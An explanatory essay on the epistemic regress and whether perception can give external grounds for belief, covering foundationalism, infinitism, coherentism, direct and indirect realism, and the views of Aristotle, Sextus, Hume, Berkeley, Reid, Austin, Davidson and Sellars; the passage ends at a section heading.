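# Can perception give external grounds for belief? The epistemic regress and the replies of direct realism, indirect realism and scientific practice

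## Why do reasons for belief seem to need a starting point outside belief?

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, starts from the fact that when people give a reason for a belief, the reason is usually another belief. That other belief helps only if there is a reason for it too, and then a reason for that reason. Philosophers call this series the epistemic regress. Most of them have thought that it must end somewhere, and that for beliefs about the world around us it ends in perception, in what people see, hear and touch. It is hard to explain how, because perception happens in a mind. If it gives people only more of the mind's own contents, the series never reaches the world.

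### Being right and being reasonable

To believe something is to take it to be true. Suppose you believe that it is raining because you believe that the window is wet. You believe that the window is wet because you looked up and saw that it was.

A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold, and that depends on your reasons for it, not on whether it is true. If you believe it is raining because you see water on your windows, but a neighbour is hosing them down under a dry sky, your belief is false but still reasonable. If you never looked up, and believe it is raining only because your horoscope promised a gloomy day, your belief may happen to be true, but you have no good reason for it. The general entry on epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Hal, a hypochondriac, is convinced that he has a fatal illness and happens to have one.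 Scientific beliefs can also be justified but false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist of the late 1700s who accepted Newton's mechanics on excellent evidence, though Einstein would later show it to be false.

A belief's ground is whatever its justification rests on. The ground of your belief about the rain is another belief, the one about the window. An external ground would be something other than one of your beliefs, though it could still be in your mind.

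People don't go through all these reasons every time it rains. Laurence BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, points out that an inference can justify a person's belief even if the person has never rehearsed it, as long as it is available if someone asks and is the person's real reason for the belief. His example is his belief that the sheet in his typewriter is the one he was typing on the day before. The regress therefore concerns which beliefs depend on which others for their justification, not the order in which a person thinks of them.

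### Following the reasons back

To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, you must be justified in believing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with someone who expects Fred to die soon because they believe he has an untreatable cancer. If their belief about the cancer is only a hunch, their prediction about his death is unjustified too.

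Your belief that it is raining rests on your belief that the window is wet, so by this rule you must be justified in believing that the window is wet. You might say that you saw it. If this is a belief about yourself and your eyes, it could be wrong (lamplight on dry glass can look much the same), so it needs support too. You might reply that your eyesight is good and the light was fine, but then you need a reason to believe that your eyesight is good. If your reason is that the optician told you so in the spring, you need a reason to trust your memory of that. Each answer is sensible, but it is a new belief that needs its own justification.

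Some philosophers add that you must also be justified in believing that your reason supports your conclusion. Someone who predicts Fred's death from a short line on his palm knows that the line is short but has no reason to think that palms have to do with lifespans. If this requirement holds, you need a justified belief that wet windows are a sign of rain, and another that your evidence for that belief is good, so the regress splits at every step into further regresses. Critics reply that supporters of the requirement confuse being justified with being able to show that you are. The argument doesn't need the requirement, since the simple rule about Fred's cancer is enough to start the regress.

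BonJour finds four ways in which the series could turn out. In terms of the rain:

- **An arbitrary stop.** You reach a belief, say that your eyesight is good, for which you have no justification at all.
- **An endless series.** Behind every belief there is another, always a new one.
- **A circle.** Sooner or later you cite a belief that you were supposed to be supporting. The window must be wet, because it is raining.
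- **A basic belief.** You reach a belief that is justified, and whose justification does not come from other beliefs.

Foundationalism is the view that the regress ends in basic beliefs. The main argument for it is that every other outcome would leave nobody justified in believing anything. Different chains of reasons could have different outcomes, but BonJour sets such mixtures aside because he thinks a mixture would generally have the same problems as its parts.

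### Aristotle and the sceptics

Aristotle discussed this argument in the fourth century BCE, in *Posterior Analytics*. He describes two groups of opponents who agree that we can understand something only by demonstrating it, that is, by proving it from something prior. One group concludes that we understand nothing, because the proofs would either go back forever or start from things that are unproved and therefore not understood. The other group thinks that everything can be proved if proofs may go in a circle. Aristotle agrees with the first group that nobody can get through infinitely many steps. He objects to the second group that, in a circle, the same thing would have to come both before and after itself. He rejects the assumption both groups share and holds that some starting points, which he calls "immediates", are understood without demonstration.

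Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, uses the same materials to reach the opposite conclusion. He probably lived in the second or third century CE. His school, the Pyrrhonian sceptics, doubted whether belief is reasonable, whereas most modern sceptics doubt only whether we have knowledge. He passes on five "modes", or patterns of argument, meant to make someone suspend judgement. Three of them are the endless series, the circle and the arbitrary stop, which he calls hypothesis. The other two, disagreement and relativity, give us a reason to ask for justification, because people disagree about everything and how a thing appears depends on who is looking and in what conditions.

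Sextus applies the argument to objects of sense before objects of thought. Suppose there is a dispute about something we perceive. If we try to settle it by something else we perceive, that will need confirming in turn, and so on without end. If we try to settle it by reasoning, the reasoning is also in dispute, and supporting it by what we perceive would be circular. In the case of the rain, a visitor might say that the window isn't wet and the glass is just old. If you run a finger down it to check, the visitor can also dispute whether your finger is wet.

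Aristotle was sure that there is understanding, so he inferred that there must be starting points. Sextus, who could find no genuine starting point, gave up the beliefs that needed one. The regress itself favours neither response, because it supports only the conditional claim that if any belief is justified, some beliefs are basic. Most philosophers have accepted that some beliefs are justified, since a person who denies this can't be justified in the denial. But BonJour, after laying out the case for foundationalism, argues that no belief could be basic. If he is right, the conditional implies that no belief is justified, as the sceptic holds.

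### What is wrong with stopping anywhere, going on for ever or going in circles

Sextus has a strong reply to anyone who stops the regress at an arbitrary assumption. If you may assume something without support, your opponent has just as much right to assume the contrary. And if assuming something were enough to establish it, you could assume that it is raining without looking out of the window.

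Michael Tooley's lecture notes *Theories of Justification* describe a complication. Suppose you are slightly drunk and have hazy memories of hearing a piece of news from Mary, from John, from Bruce and from Suzanne. You think each memory is probably mistaken, but it may still be very likely that at least one is right. With ten such memories, each independent and with a one-in-five chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 89 per cent. So beliefs that are too weak to accept individually can jointly support a belief that you should accept. This counts against the claim that justified beliefs can't come from unjustified ones. But it does little to defend ending the regress at an arbitrary belief, because the case works only if each memory has some support of its own, which a sheer guess lacks.

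The more serious objection to an endless series of reasons is that it provides only conditional justification. You are justified in believing that it is raining if the window is wet and you are justified in thinking so. You are justified in believing that the window is wet if your eyes are good and you are justified in thinking so. Even infinitely many of these conditionals would not establish that you are in fact justified in believing that it is raining. The more obvious objection, that nobody has infinitely many beliefs, is less decisive than it looks, because arguably you believe that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on without end.

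A chain of reasons that returns to its start fails for the same reason, and BonJour adds that each belief in it would have to be justified before it could be justified. Coherentists therefore defend something like the circle in a different form. They hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another as members of a whole system, so no belief has to come first. This avoids the paradox but raises the question of why a coherent system of beliefs should be about the actual world. Coherentists have answers to that question.

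### The case for going on for ever

The view that reasons for belief form an endless series had almost no defenders for most of its history. In 1978 BonJour could name only Charles Peirce as a possible defender. Since the late 1990s Peter Klein has defended the view under the name infinitism.

Klein's best argument, in *Infinitism*, is against stopping the regress at a supposedly basic belief. He asks what makes that belief a proper place to stop. If nothing does, the stop is arbitrary. If the belief has some special feature, such as coming from perception, we can ask whether that feature makes a belief more likely to be true. Answering "no" or "I don't know" undermines the stopping point. Answering "yes" supports it, but only by giving a further reason, so the regress continues. To show that the question is fair, Klein imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed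 on a Wednesday need no support. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has any reason to think that beliefs formed on a Wednesday are more likely to be true than others.

Klein thinks you need to be able to go on giving reasons, and to have given enough of them for the occasion, but you don't have to finish an infinite series. He also thinks that finding a reason for a belief gives it a kind of support it did not have before, even if you have not yet found a reason for the reason. So for him, reasoning can do more than pass along justification that was already there.

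The usual reply is to insist on that point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* quotes Carl Ginet, a foundationalist: "Inference cannot originate justification, it can only transfer it from premises to conclusion." On its own, this merely denies what Klein says. John Post and Scott Aikin have put forward a better reason for siding with Ginet, which is that endless chains of reasons are too easy to construct. Why believe that it is raining? Because it is Tuesday, and if it is Tuesday then it is raining. Why believe both of those things? Because there is milk in the fridge, and if there is milk in the fridge then it is Tuesday and, if Tuesday, raining. You can continue forever without repeating yourself, and changing "raining" to "not raining" throughout gives an equally long chain for the opposite belief. So something other than length has to distinguish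 the good chain from the bad one. Klein's answer is to restrict which reasons count as really available to a person, but his critics suspect that whatever does the restricting could have ended the regress by itself.

John Turri answers Klein's challenge to foundationalists in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, arguing that a foundationalist can strengthen a questioned belief just as well as an infinitist can. If someone challenges your basic belief, you may well be able to give a reason for it and be better off for having done so, but it doesn't follow that you had no justification until they asked. Klein also allows that a belief has to be properly caused to be knowledge. So even on his account, knowledge depends partly on how the belief came about, which is not a reason anyone gives.

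### Why perception looks like the place to stop

That leaves basic beliefs, but the regress argument doesn't show which beliefs are basic. Your belief that 2 + 2 = 4 seems to need no support from your other beliefs, and neither does your belief that you have a headache. Descartes, looking for something he could not doubt, settled on his own existence. But you can't work out from beliefs about arithmetic or your own headaches whether it will rain.

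In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume says that reasons for believing a matter of fact have to end in some fact "present to your memory or senses", or else the belief has no foundation. He gives an example in *Of the Component Parts of Our Reasonings Concerning Cause and Effect*, from the earlier *Treatise*. Most of us believe that Roman senators murdered Julius Caesar because historians agree on it. They relied on earlier writers, who relied on others, back to people who saw the murder. At our end of the chain, we see letters on a page. Without the seeing at both ends, every link would hang on another, but "there would not be anything fixed to one end of it".

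To be the starting point for a chain of reasons, perception would have to support a belief without needing support itself, and it would have to carry information from the world. Many things meet only one of these conditions. A headache needs no justification, because the word doesn't apply to headaches, but it gives you no information about the weather. A barometer in your neighbour's hall carries information about the weather, but it doesn't make your belief any more reasonable if nobody reads it.

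Perceptual experience, the conscious state of seeing, hearing or feeling something, seems as if it might provide a starting point outside belief. It isn't a belief, because the two can disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to people who have measured them and don't believe they are unequal. Since an experience is not a belief, it seems odd to ask for its justification. You can ask whether the window is really as it looks, but you can't sensibly ask what entitles it to look that way to you. And how the window looks ordinarily depends on how it is, which is why people look to find out.

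The earlier answer, "I saw it", states one more belief when taken as a report, so the regress continues. But the report came from the experience of seeing, and perhaps the regress stops there. An experience is outside your beliefs, so if it justifies anything, it is by definition an external ground.

An experience is outside your beliefs but still inside your mind, so ending the regress there achieves less than people hoped. Hume relied on the senses to support the whole chain of reasons, but in the next section of the *Treatise*, *Of the Impressions of the Senses and Memory*, he says we can never decide with certainty whether their impressions come from the object, the mind's own creative power, or "the author of our being". He adds that this makes no difference to his purpose there, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether it is raining. When you look up at the window, does perception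 give your belief a ground in the world outside, or does it only add one more item to what was already in your mind?

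## Does perceiving by means of mental states mean perceiving only mental states?

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, includes a short argument that perception only adds to what is already in the mind. *Collapsing the Belief/Knowledge Distinction*, the post that started the discussion, argues that knowledge is nothing more than belief. If someone asks how you know that the Earth is round, you might appeal to a textbook, then to the experts behind it, then to your trust in experts, and finally to something that seems obvious to you. The post concludes that we can never get outside our beliefs, and that if there is a reality beyond them, we have no access to it.

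A commenter called cubefox replied with an example of two people in exactly the same mental state. Alice and Bob each believe that there is a cup of coffee in front of them, but Bob is hallucinating. Their beliefs are arguably equally justified, yet we would say that only Alice knows there is coffee. The writer agreed that people talk this way, but thought the difference was no use to Alice. She can touch the cup, but that only supports one perception with another, and if Bob also hallucinates the feel of a cup, he will be just as convinced.

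Cubefox then pointed out that verification is internal, because it depends on the information in your mind, while the truth about whether there is a cup does not. The writer accepted this, but denied that the world could help justify our beliefs if we never reach it. In the writer's example, one person says we can't know that a stone is really there. Another offers to throw it at them, since the pain would surely prove that it is real. The first replies that the pain is "just another perception", still within the mind.

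Nine days later, in *Collapsing Collapsing the Belief Knowledge Distinction*, the writer gave up the claim that knowledge is only belief, citing Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is mostly its use. People use "belief" and "knowledge" for different purposes, so merging them only makes conversation harder. The writer called this a dissolution of the argument, not a refutation, which seems right. Cubefox had shown that a stone can be there whether or not anyone can verify it, but the person with the bruise could still ask for a reason to believe it is there.

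### The argument in four steps

Jack Lyons sets out a more careful version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016). Here, an appearance is how something looks, sounds or feels to someone, whether or not it is that way.

1. In perception, only appearances are directly present to the mind. Lyons calls this the Indirectness Principle.
2. So unless we have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate, our perceptual beliefs are not justified. This is the Metaevidential Principle.
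3. We have no good reason to think that appearances are accurate. This is the No-Good-Reason Claim.
4. Therefore our perceptual beliefs are not justified.

The usual support for the first step comes from sceptical hypotheses, in which everything appears as it does now but our beliefs about the world are false. You might be having a vivid dream, or be a brain in a vat whose sensory areas someone is stimulating. If you only ever get appearances, and appearances can mislead, it seems that you should trust them only if you have some reason to, and it is hard to see where you could get one. You can't appeal to the fact that nobody yet knows how to stimulate a brain so precisely, because you learned it by reading and listening to people, and so by trusting your eyes and ears.

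Steps 2 and 3 are enough to give the conclusion by themselves. The Indirectness Principle matters because it makes the Metaevidential Principle look plausible.

Each of the main replies rejects one of the premises. Direct realists deny the Indirectness Principle. So do idealists, who agree that only mental things are directly present to us but hold that tables and cats are mental too. Those who think perceptual beliefs about the world are basic deny the Metaevidential Principle. Most externalists also deny it, because they think perception only has to be reliable, whether or not you have a reason to think it is. Indirect realists have traditionally accepted both principles and denied the No-Good-Reason Claim, because they think an external world is the best explanation of how things appear. Coherentists usually deny that claim too, as does anyone who thinks scientists can check an observation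 without arguing in a circle.

### Three things "access" could mean

When the writer on LessWrong said that we have no access to anything beyond our own beliefs and perceptions, the word covered three different claims:

- Only a belief can justify a belief.
- Only appearances are directly present to us.
- We can't compare a belief with the world except by using other beliefs.

They sound alike, but you can hold any one of them and reject the others.

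People who think that only appearances are directly present to us can still hold that something other than a belief justifies beliefs. BonJour, who once argued that no belief could be basic, later accepted a view of this kind. As Lyons describes it, having a conscious experience includes being aware of what the experience is like, and this awareness, which isn't a belief, can justify a belief that describes the experience. People who think that only appearances are directly present can also hold that we compare beliefs with the world without relying on other beliefs. An idealist who takes a table to be a collection of appearances, for example, thinks that we encounter the table when we have those appearances.

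Suppose instead that you think only beliefs can justify beliefs, as Donald Davidson did. You can still say that we see the table itself, with nothing between it and the mind, and that seeing it causes beliefs without justifying them. You may also be able to reject the claim about comparison, though this is less obvious. On your view, a justified verdict on whether a belief matches the world must rest on other beliefs, but a comparison need not produce a justified verdict. When you expect one more stair in the dark and your foot comes down hard on the landing, the impact corrects your expectation before you have formed any belief about the floor. You can say that the jolt caused you to change your mind without justifying the change.

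Finally, comparing a belief with the world may always take other beliefs. To check whether the window is wet, for example, you need to know which window is in question and what wetness feels like. But you would need to know this even if you saw the window itself with no appearance in between. This knowledge is also needed only for checking, and a small child who sees water running down the glass may be justified in believing that the window is wet without having checked anything.

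Of the three claims, the one about appearances is the Indirectness Principle, and the one about comparison makes the No-Good-Reason Claim plausible. The third, that only beliefs justify beliefs, isn't among the sceptic's four steps, but the writer on LessWrong needed it to conclude that we are stuck inside our *beliefs*. The stone example doesn't support this claim, because pain is not a belief. If pain gives you a reason to think that something hit you, then not all your reasons are beliefs.

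### Seeing by means of something and seeing it

The quickest argument for the Indirectness Principle is that we perceive by means of mental states, so mental states are what we perceive. Hardly anyone disputes the premise, since you can't see a stone without having a visual experience. The question is whether the conclusion follows.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* gives examples of seeing one thing by means of another. When you watch a football match on television or look at your face in a mirror, you also see the image on the screen or in the mirror. You see by means of the images on your retinas too, but you don't see those images. They are links in the causal chain that lets you see the match. So needing something in order to see doesn't show that you see it. The indirect realist has to give a further reason for thinking that experiences are like the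 image on the television screen and unlike the images on the retinas.

Light takes time to reach you from a coffee cup as well as from a star. Some people argue from this delay that we perceive only mental states. A star you are looking at may have exploded long ago, so they think that what you see now must be something in your mind. The better conclusion is that we see things as they were a little while ago, or in the case of the star a long while ago.

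Michael Huemer, one of the main recent defenders of direct realism, distinguishes the object of awareness, which is what you are aware of, from the vehicle of awareness, which is the means by which you are aware of it. He thinks that indirect realists have mistaken one for the other. Huemer agrees with them that experiences are internal and that a hallucination may be exactly like a perception. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the two views do not differ up to that point, so much depends on the distinction between object and vehicle.

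Michael Tooley's notes on the book, *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, contain two objections. One is that, on Huemer's own account of awareness, anyone who has beliefs about their experiences is aware of those experiences. Huemer can accept this. You can think about your own thoughts, but you usually don't when you are thinking about the rain. Similarly, you can sometimes attend to an experience, but that doesn't make it what you see whenever you open your eyes.

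Tooley's other objection, about colour, is harder to answer. A young child looking at a ripe tomato takes it to be red, but in Tooley's view the redness the child has in mind is not a property of the surfaces of objects. Even if he is right, an intentionalist, who thinks that an experience represents the world as being some way, can reply that the child has an inaccurate experience of the tomato rather than an accurate view of something red inside the child. Similarly, a sentence that wrongly describes a tomato as blue is not itself blue and doesn't put you in touch with a blue thing.

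The distinction between vehicle and object doesn't make perception direct in every sense, though. Lyons separates five senses in which it might be direct. The first is that we don't consciously reason our way to what we perceive. The second is that we can represent a stone without first representing something else. The third is that we don't perceive the stone by perceiving another thing, the way you might "perceive" that there has been a burglary by seeing a broken window and a missing television. The fourth, which some philosophers accept, is that the stone itself is part of the experience of seeing it. The fifth is that perception justifies beliefs without help from any other justification.

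Huemer's distinction blocks the comparison with the burglary, but it doesn't make the stone part of the experience, and Huemer doesn't want it to. If you could have the same experience with no stone there, the experience alone doesn't settle whether there is one. So an indirect realist who gives up the claim that we perceive only mental states can keep a weaker claim, that our mental states could be just as they are while the world was different. People drawn to the sceptic's argument may have had this weaker claim in mind all along.

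### Stove's competition and Berkeley's tree

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it (Franklin 2002, *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*). Stove gave himself the prize for an argument that starts from the fact that whatever we know, we know through our own senses and concepts, and concludes that we can never know what things are like in themselves.

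Stove's parody is that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Alan Olding's shorter version is that we have eyes, therefore we cannot see. Both arguments move from a description of how we do something to the conclusion that we don't do it.

Franklin also compares perception to a pocket calculator. When you enter 2 + 2 and it shows 4, the wiring explains why. But a full explanation includes both the wiring and the fact that 2 + 2 is 4, because someone wired the calculator to agree with arithmetic. In the same way, an account of what goes on in your eyes and brain when you see a stone doesn't compete with the explanation that you see it because it is there.

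The argument on LessWrong is very similar to Stove's winning argument. The writer says that nothing internal can touch the external world "precisely because it is outside". But calling a stone outside the mind means that it doesn't depend on the mind for its existence. The writer would need a further argument to show that the mind can't reach it.

Stove himself was most concerned with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher and bishop who held that only minds and their ideas exist. According to Grayling's *Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism*, Berkeley starts from the claim that an apple or a tree is a collection of ideas of sense, such as colours and shapes, that occur together and that we call by one name. Later he challenges his readers to think of a tree that exists unperceived. If you imagine a tree in an empty wood, he says, you are still thinking of it, so it is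 in your mind. He argues that you can no more conceive of a thing that nobody conceives of than you can see a thing that nobody sees. In his *Three Dialogues* he offers to rest his whole case on this argument.

In the chapter *Idealism* of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell replies that "in the mind" has two meanings. When you bear a friend in mind, a thought of your friend is in your head, but your friend is not. Berkeley may likewise conclude only that a thought of the tree is in your mind. Russell thinks a competent philosopher could miss this because Berkeley's word "idea" covers both the act of perceiving and the thing perceived. The act is certainly mental, which makes it easy to assume that the thing is mental too. And although you picture the empty wood from somewhere, you don't have to picture anybody standing there.

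Russell also discusses the saying that we can't know that something exists if we don't know it. He points out that "know" changes its meaning halfway through, from knowing that something is the case to being acquainted with a thing. He says he was not acquainted with the Emperor of China but rightly judged that there was one. So even if Berkeley were right that we are acquainted only with ideas, we might still know about other things by inference.

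### The shrinking table and the bent stick

Russell thought that Berkeley had better arguments than the one about the tree. The colour you see on a table depends on the light, on your eyes and on where you are standing as well as on the table. Arguments like this rely on particular facts about how things look, so they don't commit Stove's fallacy. Many of them go by the name of the argument from illusion. Crane (2005), in *What is the problem of perception?*, picks out the clearest line of thought among them. Things sometimes appear other than they are. When they do, what we are aware of must be something other than the thing itself. So the immediate objects of perception depend on the mind. (Crane thinks that hallucination, where there may be nothing there to perceive, raises a deeper problem.)

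In the last section of his *Enquiry*, Hume gives the example of a table. The table you see gets smaller as you walk away from it, but the real table does not change. Hume concludes that only an image of the table was present to your mind.

His Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid answered that there are two kinds of size, and Huemer adopts this reply in *Objections to Direct Realism*. Linear size is how many metres across a thing is, and angular size is how wide an angle it takes up from where you are. If you face the middle of a table *w* metres wide from *d* metres away, its angular size is 2 × arctan(*w*/(2*d*)). A table that stays 1 metre wide therefore has an angular size of about 28 degrees at 2 metres, 14 degrees at 4 metres and 7 degrees at 8 metres.

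As you walk away from a table, its angular size shrinks but its linear size stays the same. Hume's argument works only if the two are the same thing. Reid could go further, because the shrinking is what you should expect if you have been looking at one table of fixed size all along. If a table 1 metre wide still took up 28 degrees of your view after you moved from 2 metres away to 4, it would have to have grown to 2 metres wide.

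This shows that the shrinking is no evidence for an inner image, since angular size is a relation between the table and the place where you stand, and is no more mental than the distance between them. It doesn't prove that you see the table directly, because an inner image of a table might shrink in the same way. Descartes had already considered the idea that we merely pick up how things look from where we stand. According to Lyons, he objected that you could have the same experience in a dream, when there is nothing there to look small. But that argument depends on dreams and doesn't need the example of the table.

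The other classic case is a straight stick that looks bent in water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument with a pencil. The pencil looks bent, so there is a bent shape in your visual field. That shape is not the pencil, which is straight, and nothing in your eye is bent in that way either, so the shape must be mental. Philosophers have called such things sense data. Seeing the pencil out of the water is the same kind of experience, so what you see then must be a sense datum too.

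One weak point in the argument is its first step, from the pencil's looking bent to there being something that *is* bent. Adverbialists, who think that having an experience is a way of sensing and not a relation to an inner object, see no reason to accept this step. They compare having an experience to David Beckham's having a beautiful free kick, which means that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he owns something, as he might own a beautiful car.

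J. L. Austin attacked the argument from illusion in the lectures that became *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). He asked why anyone would expect a straight stick to look straight in all circumstances. You see a stick partly under water, and because you see the water too, the stick doesn't look quite like a bent stick on dry land. He also objected to the argument's move from unusual cases to ordinary ones. Even if two experiences were exactly alike, they could be experiences of different kinds of thing, as when a piece of soap looks just like a lemon.

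Optics supports Austin here as geometry supports Reid. Light changes direction when it leaves water, and from straight above, the part of the pencil under the surface looks about a quarter shallower than it is. A straight pencil that slants into the water should therefore look bent, and if one looked perfectly straight, you would have reason to think it was bent.

### What the sceptic can still say

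Reid and Austin can use optics to show that tables and sticks look the way they should if we see the tables and sticks themselves. But people learned optics by looking at things, so someone who doubts that appearances are a guide to anything will doubt the optics too.

Franklin thinks Stove's diagnosis is only partly right. The classical sceptics did ask how we could get out of the prison of our own experience, but he finds a serious argument behind this question, that no mark distinguishes true appearances from false ones. If a demon were deceiving you, things might appear exactly as they do now, and the sceptic asks what in your experience favours the ordinary explanation over the demon. This argument doesn't infer scepticism from the mere fact that you have experiences. Franklin thinks there is a real problem about how we get from what is inside the head to what is outside it. The argument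 Stove judged the worst deserved its prize because it went straight from that problem to the conclusion that there is no way out.

Franklin illustrates the problem with a case from Richard Taylor's *Metaphysics*. From a train you see some stones on a hillside, in a pattern that seems to welcome you to Wales. If you think they rolled there by a natural process, and that nobody put them there as a message, you can't also treat them as a reason to believe that you are entering Wales. Similarly, Taylor thinks that if our senses came about by a natural process, we can't take what they give us as a message about the world. You might reply that evolution is not like stones rolling downhill, because animals with unreliable senses tend to die. But our reasons for believing in evolution come from the senses. The calculator doesn't help either, since we know that it agrees with arithmetic only because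 we can do sums ourselves.

So the sceptic can drop the Indirectness Principle and begin with the Metaevidential Principle. Lyons argues that no theory of what perception is could settle whether that principle is true, because it is about what makes a belief reasonable. In Crane's example, psychologists could finish explaining how vision works, and you could still ask what makes seeing a bottle a reason to believe that there is one.

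Without the Indirectness Principle, the Metaevidential Principle needs other support. Some philosophers base it on the requirement that the palm reader failed to meet, that you must also be justified in believing that your reason supports your conclusion. Lyons leaves open whether every inference has to meet this requirement. And you may not be making an inference when you see that the window is wet, if the way the window looks can justify your belief without being a belief itself.

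## Can anything but a belief justify a belief?

The window looks wet, so you believe it is wet. Donald Davidson (1983), in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, accepted that such an experience causes the belief but denied that it justifies the belief. He held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". If he is right, an experience can't end the regress.

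### Causes and reasons

Davidson asks anyone who disagrees to explain how a sensation could be related to a belief so as to justify it. One answer is that some beliefs simply are sensations. Davidson thinks Hume made this mistake by not distinguishing perceiving a green spot from perceiving *that* a spot is green. Another answer appeals to beliefs that report only that a sensation is occurring, but Davidson thinks there are no such beliefs, and that if there were, they would tell us nothing about the world. A third answer is that people can't be wrong about how things appear to them, but then beliefs about appearances need no justification, so sensations don't provide it.

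That leaves the bolder idea that a sensation justifies a belief about the world directly. Suppose you seem to see a green light flashing, and this alone justifies you in believing that one is flashing. Davidson objects that someone who knows about your sensation can say that it makes a flashing green light likely, but you can't, because you are supposed to be justified without relying on any belief about your sensation. He also asks whether the sensation would still justify you if you believed you were not having it.

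These objections rest on a point about logic. A belief has a claim as its content, so it can imply other claims or conflict with them. In Davidson's view, a sensation such as an itch has no such content, so it can cause a belief but can't stand in a logical relation to one. The cause of a belief need not justify it. A knock on the head, for example, might cause you to believe that it is raining.

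In *On an ‘Unintelligible’ Idea*, Daniel Howard-Snyder examines Davidson's arguments one at a time. He points out that nobody who thinks experiences justify beliefs has claimed that they do so merely by causing them. An experience can cause a belief and also make it likely to be true. When his wife gives him a playful pinch, he feels a little pain and believes that he is in pain. The pain has no claim as its content, but it makes his belief extremely likely to be true. Dark clouds aren't claims either, and they make rain likely. A wall's looking smooth also makes it likely that the wall is smooth.

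Davidson later objected that an experience has no subjective probability (degree of confidence) to pass on to a belief. Howard-Snyder replies that only states like belief, disbelief and indecision have a degree of confidence. If Davidson requires anything that justifies a belief to have one, he is assuming that experiences can't justify beliefs, which is what he was trying to prove.

Most people who see a green light have no belief about their sensations. Someone who believes that they are not having the sensation may well lose their justification, but only because they now have a defeater, a further reason that removes or weakens a justification they already had. As Howard-Snyder says, even if a belief is justified only when you don't have certain other beliefs, it doesn't follow that it rests on other beliefs.

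Davidson also thinks it makes no sense to check a belief against the world, because we can't get outside our skins to find out what is causing our sensations. The Vienna Circle philosopher Moritz Schlick had thought such checks were easy. When his guidebook said that a cathedral had two spires, he went and looked. Howard-Snyder defends the common-sense view that experience lets you tell a mug from an airliner without leaving your skin. A sceptic would doubt even this, but Davidson is not a sceptic.

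These replies show that an experience can be connected to the truth of a belief without being a belief, but they don't yet show that it gives you a reason to hold the belief. A barometer in your neighbour's hall is connected to the weather too, but it gives you no reason to expect rain if nobody has read it. Unlike the unread barometer, an experience is something you are conscious of. But Davidson thinks that being aware of a sensation is just having another belief, in which case that belief provides the justification, not the sensation.

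### The tie that looked green

In his 1956 lectures *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars had already attacked the idea of an awareness that counts as knowledge by itself, which he called the Myth of the Given. For Sellars, to treat something as given is to think that people can know it without inferring it or knowing anything else, and that all other knowledge of the world is judged against it. Philosophers have treated many things as given, including physical objects, but Sellars begins with sense data.

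Sellars argues that believers in sense data want to make three claims. The first is that sensing a red patch is already knowing, without inference, that the patch is red. The second is that the ability to sense red patches isn't learned. The third is that knowing something is red has to be learned, because it takes the concept of red. Any two of these claims rule out the other. A newborn baby can see colours and feel pain but hasn't learned to classify anything, so its sensations aren't knowledge. Sellars thinks the idea of the given comes from confusing the sensation, which the baby has, with the knowledge, which it doesn't.

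Sellars tests the idea that people should start from how things look and work out from there how they are. He tells a story about John, who works in a necktie shop and knows his colour words but has only ever seen things in ordinary light. When electric lighting arrives, John shows his neighbour Jim a tie and calls it green. Jim takes him outside, where they see that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, and they agree that this would be a strange change. The next time someone asks him about the tie, he stifles the word "green" and says that it is blue, though he has worked this out and can't see it. Later he learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

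Sellars thinks that when John learns to say the tie looks green, he only learns to hold back from endorsing the claim that it is green. On this view, he hasn't discovered a new and safer kind of fact underneath the riskier fact of its being green. Seeing that a tie is green involves an experience that, as Sellars puts it, makes a claim, namely that the tie is green. When John says that he sees it is green, he endorses the claim. When he says that it looks green, he reports the same kind of experience without endorsing the claim. So he couldn't have the idea of looking green without the idea of being green, and for that he has to know something about the conditions in which you can tell a thing's colour by looking.

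This is a strong objection to the view that our first beliefs are about appearances, but a weaker one to the view that experience justifies beliefs, because what you need in order to *have* a belief may be different from what justifies it. For example, you can't believe that it is raining until you have learned what rain is, perhaps from a picture book, but the picture book is not part of your evidence that it is raining.

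Sellars's further requirement does concern justification. Someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if saying so is a reliable sign of something green and they know that it is. Someone who met only the first condition would be like a thermometer, which responds reliably to heat but knows nothing. Sellars says that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to do so.

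This seems to start a regress. John can know that his reports are reliable only from past cases. He apparently must have known about those cases by observing them, which would have required him to know then that his reports were reliable. Sellars answers that John only has to know *now* that the ties in those cases were green. At the time, he may have been producing the right word out of habit. This avoids a regress back through John's past, but his present trust in his reports still depends on his memories, which need their own justification. If Sellars's requirement is right, it seems that the parts of John's knowledge have to support one another.

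The requirement is not obviously right. William Alston, who defended the idea of immediate knowledge, thought that someone too unsophisticated to give any reason could still know that there is a tree in front of them, just by forming the belief through normal perception in normal circumstances. Accepting the requirement also doesn't mean giving up on experience. In *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, John McDowell (2019) points out that Sellars's stated target was traditional empiricism, which holds that experience gives us knowledge that doesn't presuppose any other knowledge of the world.

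### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

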